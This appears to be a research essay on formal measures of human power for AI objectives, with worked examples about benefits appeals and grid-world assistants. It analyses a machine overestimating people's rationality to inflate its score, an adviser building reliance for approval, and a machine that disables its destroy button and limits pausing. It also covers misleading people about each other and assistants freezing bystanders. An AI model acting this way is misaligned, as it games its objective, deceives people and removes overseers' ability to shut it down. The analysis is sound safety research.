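Errors in a behaviour model are more dangerous when the system that uses the model benefits from them. Suppose a machine is scored on how much power it calculates that people have. If it overestimates the woman's $\beta$ as 4 and offers her 54 options instead of 19, it calculates her power as 3.80 bits when she actually has 2.03, so its score rises even though she is worse off. If anything in its training favours models that produce higher scores, it will tend to overestimate her $\beta$.

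According to *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, such wishful thinking could come from the level of detail in the machine's model of the world and the choice of possible goals, as well as from faults in training. Heitzig and Potham ask for independent attempts to make the whole approach fail. Their machine favours actions with higher scores but doesn't always take the highest-scoring one, partly to reduce the damage from an inaccurate model.

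More observation may not correct the machine, for the reason Armstrong and Mindermann gave. With 54 options, the woman picks the wrong one 73% of the time, but unless her goal is known, each choice could also be a perfect one in pursuit of an unusual goal. The machine's own actions also limit what it can learn, since a machine that never offers her a short menu gets no data on how much better she chooses from one. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a similar problem with manipulative advertising, where a system might conclude from people's purchases that they really like the products.

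A better test is to ask her what she wants before she sees the menu. The flattering model predicts that she will find it 51% of the time, but she will find it only 27% of the time, so a few dozen trials should reveal the error. To estimate a lower bound on goal revelation from logs, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also need a record of what people were trying to do. Someone other than the machine should choose when to ask, or the machine could ask mainly when the menu was short.

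## Whether an agent's errors should count against its power

Estimating a person's limits is worth the trouble only if a measure of her power ought to include them. The argument that it should has two premises:

- Power is the ability to get what one might want.
- What a person is able to get depends on which actions she can find and carry out.

If both are true, a measure that ignores a person's limits credits her with results she wouldn't get, and so overstates her power.

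Suppose a benefits office stops paying Ana and Ben by mistake. Each has a month to appeal on a twelve-page form, and the office grants every appeal with a correct form. Ana would fill in the form correctly with probability 0.9, and Ben, who reads slowly, with probability 0.3. If capability is the maximum probability of success over all policies, both have a capability of 1, since some way of filling in the form works. But it would be misleading to tell Ben that he certainly has the power to get his money back.

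Measures that ignore thinking already apply the second premise to the body. A weak arm lowers a robot's empowerment, and a man who couldn't hold a pen would score less than Ana. Anyone who accepts this but leaves out Ben's reading needs a reason to treat the two limits differently. One possible reason is that a weak hand removes actions, whereas Ben can write any answer in any box but picks some wrong ones. This reason depends on drawing the agent's boundary at the hand, though, and drawing it elsewhere would change the score, as with the unsteady woman and her lever.

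### Position and person

One objection to counting errors against power is that power belongs to a position, while skill belongs to the person who occupies it. Suppose Dora lives in a city where the office grants three appeals in ten, chosen by lot. Her capability is 0.3, the same as Ben's. An official who saw only this number couldn't tell that Dora needs fairer rules and Ben needs help with the form.

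This is a good objection to reporting a single number, but it doesn't show that Ben's limits are irrelevant. The maximum over all policies would also mislead the official, because it gives Ben a score of 1 and she would conclude that his appeal procedure works perfectly.

It is also hard to say how much of Ben's failure is due to him. If the office cut the form to two pages, his chance of success might rise from 0.3 to 0.85 even though he would read no faster, so the 0.3 depends on the form as well as on Ben.

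Sometimes only the position matters, as when the drafters of a constitution compare two offices that nobody holds yet. Even then, the most a holder could achieve may be the wrong measure. If an office has forty powers and a typical holder would remember to use ten, the drafters may learn more from the average of what likely holders would achieve.

### Equal resources and unequal scores

A measure that counts an agent's limits against its power will rate many children, slow readers and disabled people as less powerful than others in the same position. This may sound insulting, and an official might treat Ben's low score as a reason to ignore him.

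Sen's *Equality of What?* (1979) gives a reason to want unequal scores. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach*, Sen compared two people with the same resources, one of whom has a disability and can do less with them. Looking only at their resources would miss this inequality, so Sen proposed comparing what people can do and be. Ana and Ben likewise have the same resources, a form and a month, but Ben turns them into a successful appeal less often, and a measure that rates the two as equal gives nobody a reason to help him.

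Conversion also depends on a person's surroundings. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* notes that Sen often cites Adam Smith on how a country's wealth and customs affect which goods people consider necessities. Ben's slow reading would matter less in a city where people could appeal by telephone.

Whether a low score helps Ben depends on how others use it. Heitzig and Potham combine the individual powers $I_h$ of several people into

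$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h},$$

where a larger $\xi$ (xi) gives more protection to the people with the least power. Suppose a quick reader has 3 bits, a slow reader has 1 bit, and a machine can give either of them one more. With $\xi = 1$, $P$ starts at 0.68 bits. Helping the quick reader raises it to 0.83, and helping the slow reader raises it to 1.42. Even unlimited power for the quick reader would raise it only to 1. If the machine ignored their limits and rated both at 3 bits, it would have no reason to prefer the slow reader.

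If the machine used a plain sum of everyone's bits, it would instead help whoever gained most, which might often be the quick reader. Neither formula implies that Ben's wishes deserve less attention. An official who concluded that they do would be adding a premise about whose wishes count.

### Taking options away

If people choose badly from long lists, removing options can raise their measured power. Critics may therefore worry that the measure justifies letting officials or machines restrict people's choices for their own good.

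The economist Robert Sugden avoided this in *The opportunity criterion* (2004), where he proposed assessing economic systems by people's opportunities, without assuming that their preferences are coherent. His proposal rests on the intuition that opportunity and responsibility have moral value. He modelled a market in which rational traders compete for profits from consumers who aren't rational, and showed that the market satisfies his criterion in equilibrium. In a 2018 book he argued that more opportunity is in each person's interest whether or not her decisions reveal well-ordered preferences.

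Suppose a pension scheme member has the same $\beta$ of 3 as the person in the menu example. If her scheme goes from 19 funds to 100, her opportunities grow, but with $\zeta = 2$ her individual power falls by about 0.9 bits. She may get what she wants less often and still have reason to object if someone removes the 81 new funds without asking her. So one can accept Sugden's view and still define power by what people attain, provided one doesn't treat power as the only thing worth protecting.

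*Taking psychology seriously* calls Sugden's proposal a step in the right direction but argues that it makes too little use of what psychologists know. The paper draws on self-determination theory, which counts a sense of competence among people's basic needs. The right to fill in another form may do little to meet that need for someone who has failed at every form so far.

Often the scheme can keep all its funds. If it lists 19 first and puts the others behind a link that the member seldom opens, the extra funds might lower her measured power by only about 0.01 bits. An official would probably accept that loss to keep the link. A machine that strictly maximised the measure would delete the link, so its designers would need a separate rule against removing options.

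### Mistakes of one's own

Another objection to the premise that power is the ability to get what one might want is that a success rate takes the goal as given, but people also want to choose their goals and learn from their own mistakes. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, note that philosophers in the traditions of Kant and Mill describe autonomy as the capacity to live by self-chosen reasons. A woman who picks an unsuitable career for her own reasons has this kind of autonomy, which a man who prospers by obeying his father in everything may lack.

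Wilson and colleagues define agency through action that is intentional, rational and explainable. In their models, an agent always chooses well given its own beliefs and preferences, so they attribute apparently irrational behaviour to mistaken beliefs, unusual preferences or a wrong model of the world. By this standard, Ben can be fully an agent and still lose his appeal, so a low score for power does not imply that he has less agency.

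Part of the objection remains. A measure that covers many goals does reflect people's freedom to change their minds, since the obedient son scores well only if he could also attain things his father dislikes. If states record who wrote what, the list of goals can even include "win an appeal that I wrote myself". But one such goal hardly affects the total on a list of a thousand.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, defines "situational disempowerment" by outcomes, chiefly alignment with a person's own values, so people can be disempowered even when their capacities are intact. Losing a skill counts only if the person needed it to see her situation accurately, judge what she values, or act on her values. On this definition, Ben loses no power if he lets an assistant write all his appeals and forgets how to write one himself.

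Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, defines power by what a person can still guarantee, whatever an adviser says. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of her behaviour that follows the advice. For a utility $u$ and a situation $x$, her guaranteed value is

$$W_u(x,\varepsilon) = \max_{\pi}\min_{\sigma} V_u^{\pi,\sigma}(x,\varepsilon),$$

where $\pi$ is what she does when she doesn't follow the advice, and $\sigma$ is the adviser's policy. Oberman proves that more reliance never raises this value for any $u$, provided that the adviser could recommend anything the person might do alone.

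His formula uses the best $\pi$, so the only limit it includes is reliance, but we can do the same calculation with Ben's actual skill. Suppose he follows an assistant's advice on nine appeals in ten, and the advice is right 98% of the time. His chance of success is $0.9 \times 0.98 + 0.1 \times 0.3 \approx 0.91$, up from 0.3. If the advice were always wrong, it would be $0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.03$, so the chance he can guarantee has fallen to a tenth of what it was.

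In Oberman's model, reliance also grows with use:

$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t + \eta\,(1-\varepsilon_t).$$

Here $\eta$ is how strongly a message builds reliance, and $\delta$ is how fast reliance fades. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$ throughout, reliance levels off at 91%. An adviser that earns a reward for approval in each round has a reason to build reliance if the relationship lasts long enough. In one worked example, the adviser's best policy never builds reliance in sessions of 15 rounds but does in sessions of 16.

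The guarantee is a harsh standard for everyday purposes, since Ben also depends on his doctor, but it shows a loss that his success rate does not.

### Reporting three numbers

A researcher could report what a perfect agent, the best feasible strategy and the actual person would each attain, rather than choosing one measure. If there are many goals, she could calculate individual power once for each of the three. If the only goal is winning an appeal, Ben's best feasible strategy might be to start in the first week and take the form to a free advice centre, while Carl may have already missed the deadline.

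| | Perfect agent | Best feasible strategy | Actual person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Ben | 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Carl | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dora | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

This answers most of the objection about positions and persons. Ben and Dora no longer look alike, and the official can see that a reminder about the advice centre might do more for Ben than a change in the law.

We still can't tell from the gaps who is at fault. A two-page form might raise Ben's second number to 0.95 and his third to 0.85, so the office is responsible for part of both gaps. The second number also depends on whether we count the advice centre as something Ben can use or as somebody else's help.

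Three numbers also don't separate ignorance from slow thinking. At both the secret safe and the sum safe, a perfect agent who knew the code would score 1, and Nora scores almost 0. To tell the two safes apart, a researcher needs a separate score for a perfect reasoner with only Nora's information. That reasoner would be sure of opening the sum safe but not the secret one. To detect Ben's reliance on his assistant, the researcher also needs something like Oberman's guarantee.

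A longer profile makes people harder to rank. If one person scores 1, 0.8 and 0.3 and another scores 0.7 on all three, neither scores higher on every measure. Oberman accepts similarly incomplete rankings. He calls one situation at least as powerful as another only if it allows every future that the other does, and observes that a rich person who can't leave home and a poor person who can travel may each have an advantage the other lacks. An official can accept an incomplete ranking, but a machine that has to choose which of two people to help needs a way to weigh the scores against each other. Heitzig and Potham's machine uses only the third score.

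### An assistant that allows for mistakes

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* works out what such a machine would do in several small models. In one of them, a person wants the machine to do either A or B, and each of her orders is wrong with probability $\epsilon$. The machine waits for $k$ orders. It obeys if they all agree, and otherwise starts again. Her capability is

$$C_k = \frac{\gamma^k(1-\epsilon)^k}{1-\gamma^k\left(1-(1-\epsilon)^k-\epsilon^k\right)}.$$

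The numerator is the discounted chance that all $k$ orders are right. The denominator accounts for rounds in which the orders disagree and she has to try again. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, her capability is 0.891 with one order, 0.964 with two and 0.958 with three. Her capability is highest with two orders in all, so the machine would ask back once. The 2025 version stated that it would ask back twice.

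The best number of orders rises to three if she is wrong 30% of the time, but returns to two if she is wrong 48% of the time. Her confirmations are then little better than coin tosses, so each further question mostly adds delay.

The calculation assumes that her errors are independent and that the machine considers only her power at that moment. If she mixes up the names of A and B, she will confirm the wrong one every time. Her capability is then $\gamma^k(1-\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is the chance of such a mix-up, and each question lowers it.

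The result about commitments has a full proof, but the proof assumes a perfectly rational person who thinks the machine might do anything it hasn't ruled out. Under that assumption, committing to the policy it would have followed anyway is optimal for a machine that always takes the highest-scoring action, because the person can then plan around that policy. Suppose a machine intends to serve coffee when someone presses the left button and tea when she presses the right one. If the buttons have no labels, she can only guess, and with $\zeta = 2$ her power is −1 bit. If the machine adds binding labels, her power is 1 bit. Channel capacity is 1 bit in both cases, so a machine that maximised capacity would have no reason to add the labels.

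In another model, the machine has a pause button and a destroy button and can disable either. Each working button gives the person one more bit of power, but she loses the machine's help while it is paused, and loses it permanently if she destroys it. Heitzig and Potham conclude, partly from approximations and a simulation, that for most settings the machine would disable the destroy button and leave the pause button working. In the simulation, where the machine's help was worth 10 bits, the machine allowed pausing if it expected people to pause it less than about one time in eleven.

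That threshold seems to rest on a slip. For one person, the machine's objective adds up terms of the form $-2^{-\xi\eta I}$, where $\eta$ now sets how much the machine dislikes power that varies over time. The appendix uses $-I^{-\xi\eta}$ instead. With the terms from the definition and $\xi\eta = 1$, the machine allows pausing only if

$$p < \frac{1}{\gamma\,(2^{d}-1)},$$

where $p$ is the chance that people pause it, $d$ is the value of its help in bits, and $\gamma$ is the machine's discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it always allows pausing if its help is worth 1 bit. If its help is worth 3 bits, $p$ has to be below about one in seven, and if it is worth 10 bits, below about one in 1,000. The machine would still disable the destroy button unless it expected hardly anyone to press it.

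This result is uncomfortable because the more a machine overestimates its usefulness, the less willing it is to let people pause it. The model also holds $p$ fixed, so pressing the button after discovering a dangerous fault counts the same as pressing it by accident.

Heitzig and Potham only conjecture some other behaviours. They expect the machine to follow social norms that help people reach their goals, and to give someone the means to harm herself only if it believes she most probably won't. They also expect that it might mislead people about one another. Suppose two people each have a 3/4 chance of success if they hold false beliefs about each other, but chances of 1 and 1/3 if their beliefs are correct. Counting just this one goal for each person, with $\zeta = 2$ and $\xi = 1$, the machine's measure $P$ is −1.83 bits with the false beliefs and −3.32 with the true ones, so telling the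 truth lowers it by about 1.5 bits.

Including people's errors in a measure of their power doesn't always give a machine a reason to correct them. Heitzig and Potham suggest subtracting a penalty for the gap between what people believe about one another and what the machine predicts. They also suggest making the machine plan for the possibility that it will stop working or become corrupted, to discourage people from depending on it.

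The experimental evidence so far is slight. In the 2025 version, a simulated robot learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and move out of a person's way in all five training runs. This shows that the robot can increase one person's power in a small grid without knowing her goal, but the experiment doesn't test confirmation, commitments, pausing or deception.

### Helping one person at another's expense

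Researchers have more thoroughly tested assistants that maximise a person's empowerment. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) put an assistant, its user and a bystander on a 5 by 5 grid with walls and movable boxes. The assistant learned to increase the user's effective empowerment, which is how much information the user's actual moves carry about the state three steps later. They then compared the bystander's effective empowerment with its level when the assistant acted at random. They also trained assistants that inferred the user's goal and helped with it. The table gives the percentage of 100 layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment, for each kind of assistant.

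| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43 | 49 |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56 | 61 |
| Move any box | 31 | 58 |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27 | 96 |

In one layout, an assistant that could only push boxes ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. In another, the assistant never moved a box that trapped the bystander in a corner, because freeing him did not benefit the user. The random assistant would sometimes have moved the box by chance, so some failures to help count as losses in the comparison. The percentages might be lower if the comparison were with an assistant that did nothing.

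Assistants that inferred goals did the most damage when they could freeze the bystander. Yang and colleagues suspect that these assistants treated his movements as interference with the user's goal. The other assistants calculated the user's empowerment assuming that the bystander moved at random, so they had less to gain from stopping him.

A conflict can also arise without an assistant. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), two agents controlled linked pendulums, and each tried to maximise its own empowerment. In some outcomes both had high empowerment, but generally less than an agent had when it dominated the other.

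Including the user's errors in the measure wouldn't have helped the bystander in Yang and colleagues' study, because the assistant's objective didn't include him. They also tested an assistant that maximised the sum of the two people's empowerment. Among 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new objective raised his empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user collected significantly less reward under the new objective.

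Maximizing a sum can still sacrifice one person's power to another's. If the user goes from 1 bit to 5 while the bystander goes from 1 bit to none, the sum rises from 2 bits to 5. Heitzig and Potham's $P$ with $\xi = 1$ falls slightly, from 0 to −0.04, and would fall however much the user gained. Their grid experiment included only one person, so it couldn't show whether a machine trained on $P$ would avoid blocking a bystander's path.
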